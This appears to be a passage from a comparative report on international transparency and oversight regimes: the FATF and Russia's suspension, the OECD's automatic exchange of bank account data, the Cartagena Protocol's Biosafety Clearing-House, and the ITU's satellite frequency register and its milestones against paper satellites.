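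The FATF's budget of €14 million a year covers only a small fraction of what its oversight costs. Governments lend the assessors, countries under evaluation spend months preparing, and banks pay for the daily checks.

The Egmont Group has only a small secretariat, in Canada, which its member units fund. Donors support the group's training centre, and in July 2025 the heads of the units approved a new funding model to make the centre's finances more secure. Each country pays for its own intelligence unit.

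### Russia and the limits of technical judgement

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because it considered the war incompatible with its principles of security and international cooperation. It had never suspended a member before. Only four years earlier, its evaluators had given Russia's controls on money laundering fairly good marks.

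Russia's suspension bars it from meetings, but it still has to pay its fees and apply the standards. It remains a full member of the Eurasian regional body. The suspension was still in force in June 2026.

AML Intelligence reported in 2023 that Ukraine would press for Russia's blacklisting at that June's plenary. The FATF has not put Russia on either list. Plenary decisions require consensus. One objector cannot always prevent a decision, as Russia found when it failed to stop its own suspension, but a few determined members probably can. According to press reports on Pakistan's case, three members are enough to block a listing. China, India, Saudi Arabia and Brazil are members, and Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Russia had threatened India's defence and energy deals unless India helped to prevent a listing.

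There is a respectable technical argument for not listing Russia. The lists are for countries with weak controls on illicit finance, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine does not show that its banks fail to check their customers. Listing Russia to punish it for the war would have made every later listing look like a sanction. But the FATF had already set that argument aside when it suspended Russia, and Ukraine also raised matters within the FATF's remit, such as Russia's financial dealings with Iran and North Korea.

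Politics had affected the grey list before then. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was on the list because of India's efforts. Pakistan did have serious failings and corrected many of them under pressure, so the listing was both politically motivated and justified on the evidence. Russia's case suggests that a powerful country with enough supporters can avoid the same scrutiny. The OPCW is less exposed to this weakness, since a two-thirds majority was enough to suspend Syria's rights over Russian objections.

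## Automatic exchange of bank account data between tax authorities

Each year, more than 110 tax authorities send one another details of the accounts that foreign residents hold with local banks. They do this without being asked, whether or not anyone suspects the owners of evading tax, whereas analysts on the Egmont network have to decide which country to ask about a suspicious payment. The tax authorities follow the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly rich countries, developed in 2014 with the G20 governments. An associated body with more than 170 members, the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, monitors how countries apply the standard.

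### The American law behind the standard

Until the 2010s, a tax authority that wanted foreign bank data usually had to name the taxpayer and explain its suspicion, so requests did little to uncover accounts it didn't know about. After the Swiss bank UBS admitted in 2009 to helping Americans hide money, the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010. The act required banks worldwide to report their American customers to the US tax authority. A bank that refused would lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, including interest and dividends.

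Few large banks could afford to refuse, but many could not comply without breaking secrecy or privacy laws at home. To solve this, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed with the United States in 2012 that banks would report to their own governments, which would pass the data on. Once banks had built systems to find American customers, finding other foreigners cost much less. In April 2013 the same five governments announced that they would exchange data among themselves on the American model.

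EU law added to the pressure on member states to share data. A member state that gave a non-EU country wider tax cooperation could not refuse the same to other member states, so Luxembourg could hardly report account data to the United States while withholding it from Germany. By the end of 2014, about 100 jurisdictions had promised to start exchanging data in 2017 or 2018, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025).

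Tax Research UK's *Another campaign win this time to the tune of €5 trillion* (2020) credits campaigners for tax justice with this change. Public anger after the financial crisis helped, but campaigners had been asking for automatic exchange for years before the American threat. The political scientist Lukas Hakelberg has argued that US market power was decisive. Foreign banks would have had little to lose by ignoring the same law if a small country had passed it. Switzerland's behaviour also fits his view. Knobel and Michel observe in *Switzerland has done little more than bare minimum to improve transparency* (2026) that the country tends to accept such reforms only after sustained international pressure.

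### What a bank has to find out

New customers must sign a statement of where they are resident for tax, with their tax number and date of birth. The bank checks whether the statement is plausible given the identity documents it already collects to prevent money laundering. For accounts that existed before the rules, the bank searches its records for signs of foreign residence, such as a foreign address or telephone number. If such an account holds more than $1 million, the bank must also ask the employee who looks after the customer.

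The rules are harder to apply to accounts held by companies. When a company mainly holds investments, the bank must identify the people who control it, usually anyone who owns more than 25% of it. The bank does not have to do this for an ordinary trading business, so a tax evader has a reason to make a shell company look like one.

Evaders can also lie about where they live. Some countries sell citizenship or residence to investors, who can then show a bank their new papers while still living and owing tax elsewhere. The economists Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska found that deposits in tax havens rose after countries began to sell citizenship, which suggests that some buyers use it to hide where they live.

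### One account, from Singapore to Lisbon

The account below is invented. Ana, who lives in Lisbon, opens it at a bank in Singapore in January 2025.

1. Ana names Portugal as her tax residence and gives her Portuguese tax number. The bank compares this with her passport and home address.
2. In spring 2026 the bank reports the 2025 figures to Singapore's tax authority: a year-end balance of €240,000, interest of €3,100, dividends of €5,400 and €60,000 from selling shares. It uses a standard XML file, which puts each item in a labelled field so that any country's software can read it.
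3. The authority gathers the accounts of all Portuguese residents into one package and encrypts it so that only Portugal can open it.
4. By the end of September 2026 it sends the package through the Common Transmission System, which the Global Forum manages and every participating country uses.
5. Portugal's tax authority decrypts the package and matches Ana's number with her tax return. She declared no foreign income. At Portugal's 28% rate she owes €2,380 on the interest and dividends, plus any penalty.

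Portugal's tax authority learns of the account about 20 months after Ana opened it. It also has to ask her what she paid for the shares, because the bank reports the sale price, not the profit.

The Swiss tax authority said the data in its first exchange, in 2018, included the account owner's name, address and tax number, the bank, the balance and the income, Swissinfo reported.

### Two conditions for receiving data

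A country can receive account data only from countries with which it has a legal agreement. Almost all exchanges use a multilateral tax convention and a more detailed agreement between tax authorities, under which each government names the partners it will exchange with. Participants are supposed to accept every country that wants their data and can protect it, so a financial centre cannot pick only undemanding partners.

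The country must also pass a confidentiality assessment. The nine requirements in the OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment* cover secrecy law, information security and penalties for misuse. A tax authority has to vet its staff, limit employees to the files they need, log who opens them, and tell foreign partners about any breach. Its security must meet the ISO 27000 series of international standards or an equivalent. According to OECD guidance, security experts from member countries carry out the assessment before the first exchange and again afterwards, and they have begun a third round.

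Countries that do not meet the confidentiality requirements for receiving account data can still send it. TicinoNews' *La Svizzera ha scambiato dati finanziari con 113 Stati* (2026) reports that Switzerland exchanged information on about four million accounts in 2026. It exchanged data in both directions with 86 states. Another 27 sent data to Switzerland but received none, 14 because they did not meet the confidentiality requirements and 13 because they had chosen not to receive any. Places with no income tax, such as the Cayman Islands, have little use for the information.

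### What happens after a breach

In July 2019 a hacker broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and gave a large amount of its data to the media. According to Tax Notes, the breach affected about four million living Bulgarians and 1.1 million dead ones. The stolen files included bank data from other countries.

The Global Forum suspended the obligation to send data to Bulgaria and dispatched a team of security experts, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019). Switzerland withheld the data it was due to send that September. It would resume sending data once the Global Forum approved Bulgaria's repairs, according to International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria*. Bulgaria still sent data to 65 partners that year.

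This penalty is quicker and more precise than those available to most treaty bodies. It needs no vote and takes away the benefit that the careless country joined for. It does not help the people whose details leaked, although they may have a claim in national courts. In a 2023 case about this breach, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear of misuse can itself count as damage.

Curaçao suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its safeguards. The Curaçao Chronicle reported that ransomware had hit the island's tax office that July. Officials saw no sign at the time that data had been stolen, and the OECD does not link the attack to the suspension.

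The hacker did not attack the transmission system, and the OECD maintains that it is secure. Filippo Noseda, a partner at a London law firm with wealthy clients, asked the OECD in *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission* (2025) how many countries had suffered breaches and whether it had sought assurances that no member had built a "back door" into the system. He wrote that his earlier letters had gone unacknowledged. His firm's clients would benefit from less exchange, but it is reasonable for the public to know how many breaches there have been.

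Governments also stop sending data for political reasons. Switzerland suspended its exchange with Russia in September 2022 because of the attack on Ukraine, according to Swissinfo, and still sent nothing in 2026.

### Who checks the banks

Each government supervises its own banks, and the Global Forum reviews whether it does so properly. No international inspectors examine the banks' files. The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reports that 97% of 118 jurisdictions had laws fully or substantially in line with the standard, but practice lagged behind. Reviewers had examined practice in 108 jurisdictions, of which only 68 were "on track", 19 needed substantive improvement and 21 had fundamental deficiencies.

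A receiving country can spot a wrong tax number in the data it gets, but not an account that was never reported. If Ana's bank had believed a false statement that she lived in Dubai, Portugal would have received no data about her account and had no reason to ask for it. IAEA inspectors in Iraq similarly failed to detect undeclared nuclear activities before the 1991 Gulf War.

Of the jurisdictions that promised to begin exchanging data, 97% have done so. Trinidad and Tobago promised to start in 2018 but had not by late 2025, even though the EU put it on its first tax blacklist in 2017.

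### Accounts, assets and recovered tax

The OECD announced that tax authorities exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion in 2024, up from 47 million accounts holding about €5 trillion in 2018. The average account in 2024 held roughly €75,000, so the system mostly gathers data on people of moderate means, many of whom had always declared their accounts.

The OECD also counts at least €135 billion in extra tax, interest and penalties. That total includes voluntary disclosures, offshore investigations and older exchanges on request, so nobody can attribute all of it to automatic exchange. Much of it is back tax, which governments can collect only once.

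Tax authorities may not use the data they receive. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors found that EU members made too little use of the information they sent each other.

### Did offshore evasion fall?

Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage (2020) used international banking statistics to compare deposits in offshore centres with deposits elsewhere, before and after the standard took effect. They estimated that it reduced foreigners' offshore deposits by 11.5%. In an OECD working paper, Pierce O'Reilly and colleagues (2019) associated automatic exchange with a fall of 22%. The two papers cover different countries and dates, and the OECD was evaluating its own standard.

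Neither figure measures evasion. Deposits fall whether owners bring their money home or hide it better. The statistics also record a shell company's account under the company's country, so money that a German holds through a Panamanian company is counted as Panama's.

A Danish study by Hjalte Boas, Niels Johannesen and colleagues (2024) avoids much of this problem by linking reports from foreign banks to individual tax returns and to transfers from abroad. After exchange began, Danes moved money home and declared more foreign income. The estimated reduction in offshore tax evasion was about 70%. Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority, so the reduction is probably smaller in other countries.

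In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated that households worldwide held wealth worth about 10% of world GDP offshore, as they had a decade earlier, but that the share escaping tax had fallen from nearly all of it to about a quarter. The untaxed share is an informed guess, but the decline is consistent with the Danish evidence.

Some depositors instead moved their money out of reach. Under the older treaties on exchange by request, Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman (2014) had found that depositors shifted money to havens that had signed fewer treaties. The new standard covers most havens but not property. Jeanne Bomare and Ségolène Le Guern Herry found that purchases of British property through offshore companies rose among investors from countries newly exposed to the standard. They estimate that about a quarter of the money that left the havens went into property.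 Casi and colleagues found that money also moved to the United States, where deposits from abroad rose.

### The United States stays outside

The United States, whose FATCA law led to the common standard, has never joined it. It relies instead on FATCA and its agreements with individual governments. Many of these agreements promise some data in return, but the United States sends much less than it receives. For example, it reports interest paid to foreign individuals and some American dividends, but it does not report account balances or identify the foreigners who control a company that holds an account.

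The OECD notes that in its agreements, the US government acknowledges the need for equal exchange and commits to supporting the necessary legislation. Congress has not passed that legislation. The common standard partly compensates by requiring banks in other countries to identify the people behind certain American investment vehicles, but this does not cover accounts held in the United States. Other governments could in theory threaten American banks with a withholding tax of their own, but none has imposed one, and the United States already has the data it wanted.

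### Poor countries and the cost of admission

The OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings* explains that developing countries without a financial centre did not have to meet the 2017–2018 deadline, because they had limited capacity and tax evaders were less likely to use them. They could join when ready. VATupdate's *OECD strengthening capacities to advance tax transparency and mobilise domestic resources* (2026) reports that by early 2026, 54 developing countries had committed to exchanging data and 41 were doing so.

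Countries that join the exchange have much to gain. Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026) reports that in 2024 developing countries sent data on accounts worth €440 billion and received data on accounts worth €2.7 trillion, six times as much. But little of the data they received went to Africa. The table combines figures from RegFollower, a tax news service, and the OECD's *Continued progress on transparency and exchange of information for tax purposes*.

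| Region | Jurisdictions exchanging | Accounts reported to them in 2025 | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15 | 76 million | €4.1 trillion |
| Latin America | 10 | More than 5 million | €463 billion |
| Africa | 8 | Nearly 3 million | €259 billion |

The confidentiality condition keeps some countries waiting for years. For the 2022 round, the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 101 countries on around 3.4 million financial accounts* also reported 14 partners that failed it, the same number as in 2026, though not necessarily the same countries. The condition is defensible because a leaked list of rich residents could help kidnappers and extortionists, but Bulgaria had passed its assessment before the hack. Excluded governments can fairly object that they bear the cost of collecting data for Switzerland and receive no data on their own residents' Swiss accounts.

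The Global Forum offers training and advice, and helped 107 jurisdictions in 2025.

### Crypto-assets and the running costs

Savings moved from a bank into bitcoin fall outside the original standard. The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework closes part of that gap by requiring exchanges and brokers to report each customer's yearly purchases, sales and transfers. The first countries will exchange this data in 2027, and 75 had committed by December 2025. Switzerland will start in 2028. On 25 November 2026 its government approved 57 possible partners, but it will send data only to those that ask for it and fully meet OECD standards, according to *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (Faridi, 2026). Tax authorities will still find it hard to see trades that people make directly with each other, without a broker.

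The United States may take part this time, as a White House working group recommended in July 2025 that it adopt the crypto framework. It could then share more information about foreigners' crypto holdings than about their bank accounts.

A revised version of the bank standard, also due in 2027, adds electronic money and central bank digital currencies. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 plan to apply it on time and 40 want up to three more years.

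The Global Forum's secretariat works inside the OECD, but the forum's members fund it through annual fees, which are higher for larger economies. Donors finance much of the training, and the countries that use the transmission system share its cost. Banks and national tax offices do most of the work at their own expense. Switzerland alone has about 9,000 financial institutions that must report.

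## The Biosafety Clearing-House for genetically modified organisms

The Biosafety Clearing-House is an online database on genetically modified organisms that anyone can read, unlike the account data that tax authorities exchange, which they encrypt. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity runs it from Montreal for the 173 parties to the Cartagena Protocol, which took effect in 2003. Of the systems compared here, it comes closest to a shared international database of regulatory decisions, although no inspectors check the entries.

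### What each country must post

The protocol covers living organisms with a new combination of genes made by modern biotechnology. Seeds and whole grain count as living, but flour and oil do not. Under the 2000 Cartagena Protocol, each party must post:

- its laws, regulations and guidelines on these organisms, and any agreements with other countries about them
- summaries of its risk assessments
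- its final decisions on importing the organisms or releasing them into the environment
- a contact point for reports of accidental releases
- any illegal shipments it discovers
- its periodic national reports

Each party must also name the national authority that takes the decisions.

The rules for seed and grain differ. Before the first shipment of a modified seed for planting, the importing country must be notified and normally has 270 days to decide. During the negotiations, the big grain exporters, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, resisted applying this procedure to bulk grain. Under the compromise, a country that approves a crop for its own market must post the decision to the Clearing-House within 15 days if the crop might be exported for food, feed or processing. For most of the trade, the database therefore replaces direct notification, and other governments have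 to notice the entry and decide whether their own law requires an approval.

### Common formats and the identifier

Each kind of record has a standard form, called a common format, so a Japanese decision and a Kenyan one have the same fields. Many of these fields have a fixed list of answers. A decision record links to separate records on the organism, the risk assessment and the authority responsible. According to a Biosafety Clearing-House factsheet, each party appoints one focal point to manage its national records. Other contributors can add reference material, such as descriptions of genes, but they cannot enter decisions on a government's behalf.

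The records for one organism share a nine-character code that the OECD designed. The code for HB4, a drought-tolerant wheat from the Argentine company Bioceres, is IND-00412-7. The letters stand for the developer, the next five characters for the particular genetic modification, and the last digit is a check. To calculate it, count A as 1, B as 2 and so on, add up all the characters, and then add the digits of the result:

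*9 + 14 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 34, and 3 + 4 = 7*

If someone mistypes a character, the check digit usually no longer matches, but it still matches if they swap two characters. When breeders cross two modified plants, they join the two plants' codes with an "x".

### One wheat in five countries

HB4 was the first genetically modified wheat that any country cleared for farmers to grow. Argentina approved it in 2020 on condition that Brazil, its largest wheat customer, accepted it too.

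| Country | Party? | Decision on HB4 | Duty to post it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Flour imports, November 2021 | None, since flour is not living |
| Argentina | No | Growing and sale without the condition, May 2022 | None |
| Nigeria | Yes | Use in food and feed, 2022 | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | Growing and sale, March 2023 | Yes, within 15 days |
| Paraguay | Yes | Growing, 2023 | Yes, within 15 days |
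| United States | No | Growing, August 2024 | None |

A grain trader who searches for the code should find the decisions that Brazil, Nigeria and Paraguay had to post, along with any that Argentina and the United States chose to add. The trader may not find the law behind Paraguay's decision. In June 2026 Paraguay was one of seven parties that reported having some biosafety rules in force but had posted either none of them or only an outline framework.

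### What is missing

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) lists those seven, along with the countries responsible for most of the other gaps described below.

| Required item | Parties without it, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Focal point for the Clearing-House | 2 (Afghanistan and Myanmar, which the secretariat cannot currently contact) |
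| Rules that the government reports having | 7 |
| National authority that takes decisions | 13 |
| Contact point for accidental releases | 25 |
| Latest national report, due in February 2026 | 38 |

Many of the countries without a contact point for accidental releases are small or poor, but they also include Brazil, which plants more modified crops than any country except the United States, and Romania, an EU member.

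The table cannot include decisions that governments never posted, because nobody has a complete independent list of them. The compliance committee can find some omissions by comparing a country's periodic report with its database entries. It did this systematically before the parties' 2024 meeting, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. In 2026 it found many cases where governments had mentioned illegal or accidental shipments in their reports but had not posted them to the database.

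The official review of the protocol is less demanding. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* uses parties' own questionnaire answers to measure how many of them post the compulsory information, so a government that wrongly believes its records are complete would improve the score. The review uses the database itself to measure the share of decisions accompanied by a risk assessment.

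Posted records also go out of date. In December 2025 an advisory group of national officials and outside experts asked the secretariat to detect broken links automatically, identify missing fields and delete duplicates, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Informal Advisory Committee on the Biosafety Clearing-House* (2025). Many laws are hosted on national websites, so a broken link leaves the reader with little more than a title. The group also cautioned against using large language models for the scientific information.

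ISAAA, an organisation that promotes modified crops, has called progress on the database "incomplete, unutilized and incomprehensible". ISAAA runs a competing database and so has an interest in criticising this one, but the committee's figures support the claim that it is incomplete. The claim that nobody uses the Clearing-House is harder to test, because the official review counts users and visits, which don't show whether a regulator used a foreign risk assessment or a customs officer checked a cargo.

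### A committee that mostly writes letters

The compliance committee has 15 members, three from each UN region, who serve as individuals. Under the procedures in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the First Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2004), it can advise a country, recommend financial or technical help and ask for an action plan. The meeting of the parties can also issue a caution or publish the case in the Clearing-House. The procedures do not provide for fines, trade restrictions or the loss of a vote.

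By June 2026 the committee was following 18 action plans from countries without adequate biosafety laws. It had asked eight other countries for plans, and six of them had ignored repeated requests. The committee concluded that it had "exhausted its means of written communication" with these six and decided to invite them to online meetings.

The committee's persistence sometimes works. Mauritania has posted its biosafety law, and the committee says its efforts have made the database more complete and accurate. It has had much less success getting countries to pass laws, which the officials who answer its letters have no power to do. Kyrgyzstan reported that it had adopted a law but had not yet posted it.

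The parties cautioned Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea in 2024 for failing to submit national reports. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries, offered them money to write the reports. Belize and Libya accepted the money and submitted their reports. Papua New Guinea still owes reports from three rounds, the oldest due in 2015. Because the money and the caution came together, we can't tell which persuaded Belize and Libya, but I doubt a caution alone would help a ministry that has nobody to write the report.

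In June 2026 the committee proposed that the parties ask it to consider further measures against Papua New Guinea and report back at the meeting after next, which would delay any new measure until at least 2028. The parties met in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted eight decisions under the protocol, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026).

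### Who pays for the database and the people who fill it

Assessed contributions from the parties pay for the secretariat's core work on the protocol, including the central database. The protocol's core budget for 2019 was about $2.7 million, or 15% of the budget it shares with its parent convention and another protocol. Separate trust funds hold voluntary contributions for additional projects and travel by delegates from poorer countries.

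The parties have not always given the database enough priority. In 2018 they repeated their previous meeting's request for adequate staff and money to maintain it, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. They also adjourned their 2024 talks in Cali without agreeing on the joint budget. They adopted the budget at a resumed session in Rome in February 2025, according to *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks.

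Governments have to pay their own officials to enter the records. The Global Environment Facility has financed three successive training projects for poorer countries, run by the UN Environment Programme. The latest also supported a network of regional advisers whom national officials could ask for help.

That project had closed by December 2025. The advisory group praised it and asked the secretariat to keep promoting its training materials and to explore placing the network permanently under another of the convention's programmes. The duty to post records continues, but the advisers' help depended on a temporary grant.

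The GEF Independent Evaluation Office found in 2005 that an earlier round of GEF funding had helped more than 130 countries draft national biosafety frameworks, which were plans for laws and institutions. It also found that the projects had too little money and that the work was more complicated than expected. Two decades later, some of the seven countries with no posted rules still have only such a framework in the database.

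Funding that arrives late can be almost as damaging as none. In December 2025, less than three months before national reports were due, GEF funds had not reached many eligible countries. *Upcoming deadline to submit the fifth national report*, a reminder from the secretariat by Jafry, counted only 24 reports as the deadline approached, but 119 parties had filed by the deadline. The official review considers only reports that arrived on time, so it left out 54 parties, probably including many of those with the weakest administrations.

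More help may come from the GEF, which has set aside part of its new funding round for global or regional biosafety projects. But the round itself is smaller, and at talks in August 2026 the African Group put the cut at close to 27%.

### Countries outside the treaty

Three of the five countries that plant the most modified crops, the United States, Argentina and Canada, have not joined the protocol. The United States cannot join because only parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity may do so. President Clinton signed the convention in 1993, but the Senate has never approved it.

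The protocol requires its parties to encourage non-parties to contribute information, and the United States, which is not a party, has voluntarily posted decisions on its crops. This suits American exporters, since foreign regulators may approve a crop sooner if they can easily find its risk assessment. The US government decides what to post and when, with no 15-day deadline. The compliance committee cannot pursue the United States for a missing record, and the country pays nothing towards the protocol's core budget.

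Voluntary posting works best for crops that a company wants to sell. In 2006 traces of an experimental rice turned up in American exports to Europe, although its developer, Bayer, had ended field trials years earlier and never marketed it. Bayer later agreed to pay US farmers up to $750 million. *Intervention on BCH* (2014), a statement by campaigners to the protocol's parties, used the case to argue that governments should share information about field trials too. The 15-day rule exempts field trials, so it would not have covered this rice even if the United States had been a party.

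Gene-edited crops are creating another gap. Argentina, Brazil and Japan, among others, do not regulate many edited plants as modified organisms if they contain no foreign DNA, so their regulators may have no decision to post. An empty search result can therefore mean that nobody has applied to sell the crop, that the government has not updated its records or that its law requires no approval.

### What an open database achieves without inspectors

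False entries are probably a much smaller problem than missing ones. A government has little reason to invent an approval, and the company that applied for it would notice a mistake. Campaigners, competitors and foreign regulators can also read the entry, but they can't read the confidential declarations that chemical plants make to the OPCW.

Outsiders can also look for omissions by comparing the Clearing-House with overlapping databases run by the OECD and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. A crop that appears in one and not another may point to a missing record. The advisory group wants national authorities to align what they report to each database. Such comparisons cost far less than inspections, but they check only the records and cannot show whether a risk assessment was sound or whether a ship is carrying the approved variety. Someone has to review the science or test the grain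 to establish that, and the Clearing-House can help only by supplying the assessment or a suitable laboratory method.

The protocol's drafters expected gaps in the Clearing-House's records, so a country's failure to post a decision on importing a crop for food or feed implies neither consent nor refusal. An exporter can use the Clearing-House to find out which authority to ask and what other countries have decided, but should still get an answer from the importing government before shipping.

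## The international register of radio frequencies and satellite orbits

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva keeps the Master International Frequency Register, which lists the frequencies that transmitters use and, for satellites, their orbits. Governments compete to register frequencies, whereas they sometimes take years to post their decisions on modified crops. Two satellites that transmit on the same frequency from nearly the same direction can interfere with each other's signals. Before spending several hundred million dollars on a satellite, an operator therefore wants to know that nobody can later operate another that would interfere with it.

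### What an entry is worth

Under the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds the ITU's member states, an entry that passes examination has a "right to international recognition". The ITU explains that other governments must then take the entry into account when they assign frequencies, to avoid harmful interference. A government can also register a use that does not conform to the treaty, but only for information. A station operating under such an entry may not cause harmful interference to conforming stations or claim protection from them.

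For most satellites, the country that files first has priority, and countries that file later must avoid interfering with its satellites. This favours countries that had space programmes early. After developing countries objected, members set aside some frequencies and divided them among all countries in advance, so each country has an orbital position it can take up when it is ready.

### A satellite's path into the register

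Only governments can file, so a company has to file through one. Suppose a Kenyan firm wants to operate a television satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite appears to stand still from the ground.

1. Kenya sends the ITU a description of the satellite, its position and its frequencies. The ITU alerts other governments through an "advance publication", which it now usually generates from Kenya's more detailed request for coordination. The date on which the request arrives fixes Kenya's place in the queue and starts a seven-year clock.
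2. The ITU's technical staff, the Radiocommunication Bureau, identify the countries whose systems the satellite might disturb. Those countries have four months to comment. Kenya then has to coordinate with them, which means negotiating details such as lower power or a narrower beam, often for years.
3. Kenya notifies the ITU of the final design, no earlier than three years before the satellite enters service. It also names the manufacturer and the launch company.
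4. The Bureau examines whether the frequencies match the uses the treaty allows and whether Kenya has completed coordination. If one country still objects, the Bureau can enter the satellite on condition that Kenya stops any interference it causes to that country's system.
5. Kenya must bring the frequencies into use before the seven years run out. The satellite has to stay at its position, able to transmit, for 90 days in a row. Otherwise the Bureau cancels the entry.

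Under several of these procedures, a government that does not reply in time counts as having no objection. After fighting resumed in Iran in February 2026, the Bureau protected the country by treating it as objecting to every filing that might affect Iran, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). Iran has since started sending its own comments again.

### Milestones for a constellation of 1,000 satellites

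The seven-year rule was designed for single satellites, so the operator of a large constellation could satisfy it by launching one satellite and keep its priority for all the rest. In 2019, members therefore added deployment milestones for constellations in the main broadband frequencies. The table applies these milestones to a filing for 1,000 satellites. Each example of a shortfall assumes that the operator met the earlier deadlines.

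| Years after filing | Satellites required | Example of a shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | None in orbit | Entry cancelled |
| 9 | 100 (10%) | 60 in orbit | Entry cut to 600, ten times the number in orbit |
| 12 | 500 (50%) | 200 in orbit | Entry cut to 400, twice the number in orbit |
| 14 | 1,000 (100%) | 850 in orbit | Entry cut to 850 |

An operator whose entry is reduced to 600 satellites can still try to launch the other 400, but it needs a new filing for them, which ranks behind all earlier filings.

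The Radio Regulations Board, twelve part-time experts elected by the member states, can relax these deadlines. In 2023 it excused a Liechtenstein filing, 3ECOM-1, from the first milestone, partly because the operator had a plan to meet the second, in June 2026. By 2026 the operator had changed its plan and hoped to launch 24 satellites in May, but the rocket it was negotiating to use failed in January. It signed a contract with another launch company two days after the June deadline. In July the Board put the deadline on hold and asked why the plan had changed since 2023. Space Intel Report wrote in November that the ITU had given more time to Open Cosmos, a European company whose plan for 24 satellites matches this filing, but had halved its constellation.

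### Paper satellites

A place in the queue costs little and may become valuable, so governments file for satellites they may never launch. Engineers call these "paper satellites". They burden later applicants, who have to coordinate with systems that may not exist, and the Bureau, which has to process every filing.

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people with no satellites, claimed 16 geostationary positions between 1988 and 1990. Tongasat, a company in which the king's daughter held a large share, planned to lease the positions to foreign operators. Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that then ran most international satellite links, accused Tonga of speculation. Tonga gave up most of its claims, kept six positions and offered them for about $2 million a year each. The accusation had some merit, but rich countries had also filed for more positions than they used, and leasing positions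 was one of the few ways a small state could earn money from space.

Recent claims are far larger. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, and China filed for almost 200,000 in two constellations in December 2025. Either figure is many times the number of satellites ever launched. Andrew Falle and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2023, counted filings made between 2017 and 2022 for more than a million satellites.

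The ITU's members have tried several remedies:

- **Evidence of a real project.** Since 1997 governments have had to name the manufacturer and launch company and give the contract dates. But the information can arrive late in the process, and the Bureau does not audit the contracts. Members also discussed a deposit that genuine operators would get back, but never adopted it.
- **A minimum stay in orbit.** Members introduced the 90-day rule in 2012. Some operators responded by moving one satellite from position to position to keep several claims alive. Since 2015 governments have had to disclose where a satellite was used before, but they may still move it.
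- **Checks on existing entries.** The Bureau can ask a government to show that a satellite is operating. China did not answer such a request about a network called BLMIT-1, or two reminders, and in July 2026 the Board ordered the Bureau to delete the entry.
- **Few extensions.** The Board gives extra time mainly for events outside the operator's control. At the same meeting it refused Australia two more years for a satellite that was running four years late, because the operator had knowingly chosen an unproven design. SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026) reports another refusal that month.

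These rules eventually remove unused claims from the register, but they have not discouraged governments from making them. Rwanda and China both filed after members had agreed on the milestones. Rwanda can keep its place in the queue without a satellite in orbit until 2028, and China can do so until the end of 2032. Where the milestones apply, China would then need about 19,000 satellites by the end of 2034 to keep its full claim.

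### Filing fees and freely chosen contributions

The ITU charges for processing satellite filings. A coordination request for an ordinary satellite has typically cost between 20,000 and 33,000 Swiss francs (CHF), and a notification between about CHF 31,000 and CHF 58,000, with higher charges for very complex constellations. Each member state gets one free filing a year. If nobody pays an invoice within six months, the Bureau cancels the filing. This penalty is strong because a replacement filing starts at the back of the queue.

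The fees are too low to deter a speculator who hopes to lease a position for millions, and they do not cover the ITU's costs. The *Draft Biennial Budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) estimated the full cost of this work at CHF 22.8 million a year and proposed to recover CHF 18 million. The version members approved, the *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025), forecasts only CHF 14.5 million in fees for 2026, about 9% of a total budget of CHF 160.1 million. The ITU's other income therefore subsidises satellite operators by about CHF 8 million a year. The Bureau also has a backlog of satellite filings, and members have agreed to fund extra staff for two years to clear it.

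Member states contribute CHF 113.2 million of the 2026 budget. Unlike members of the IAEA and the OPCW, they choose how much to pay. Each picks a contribution class, which is a number of "contributory units" currently worth CHF 318,000 each per year. Only the poorest countries and some very small ones may choose the two lowest classes. The amounts below are calculated from the classes in the ITU's *Contributory Units* (2026).

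| Member | Units | CHF per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 11,130,000 |
| Japan | 30 | 9,540,000 |
| Germany | 25 | 7,950,000 |
| China | 20 | 6,360,000 |
| Norway | 5 | 1,590,000 |
| Iran | 1 | 318,000 |
| Rwanda | 1/4 | 79,500 |
| Tonga | 1/16 | 19,875 |

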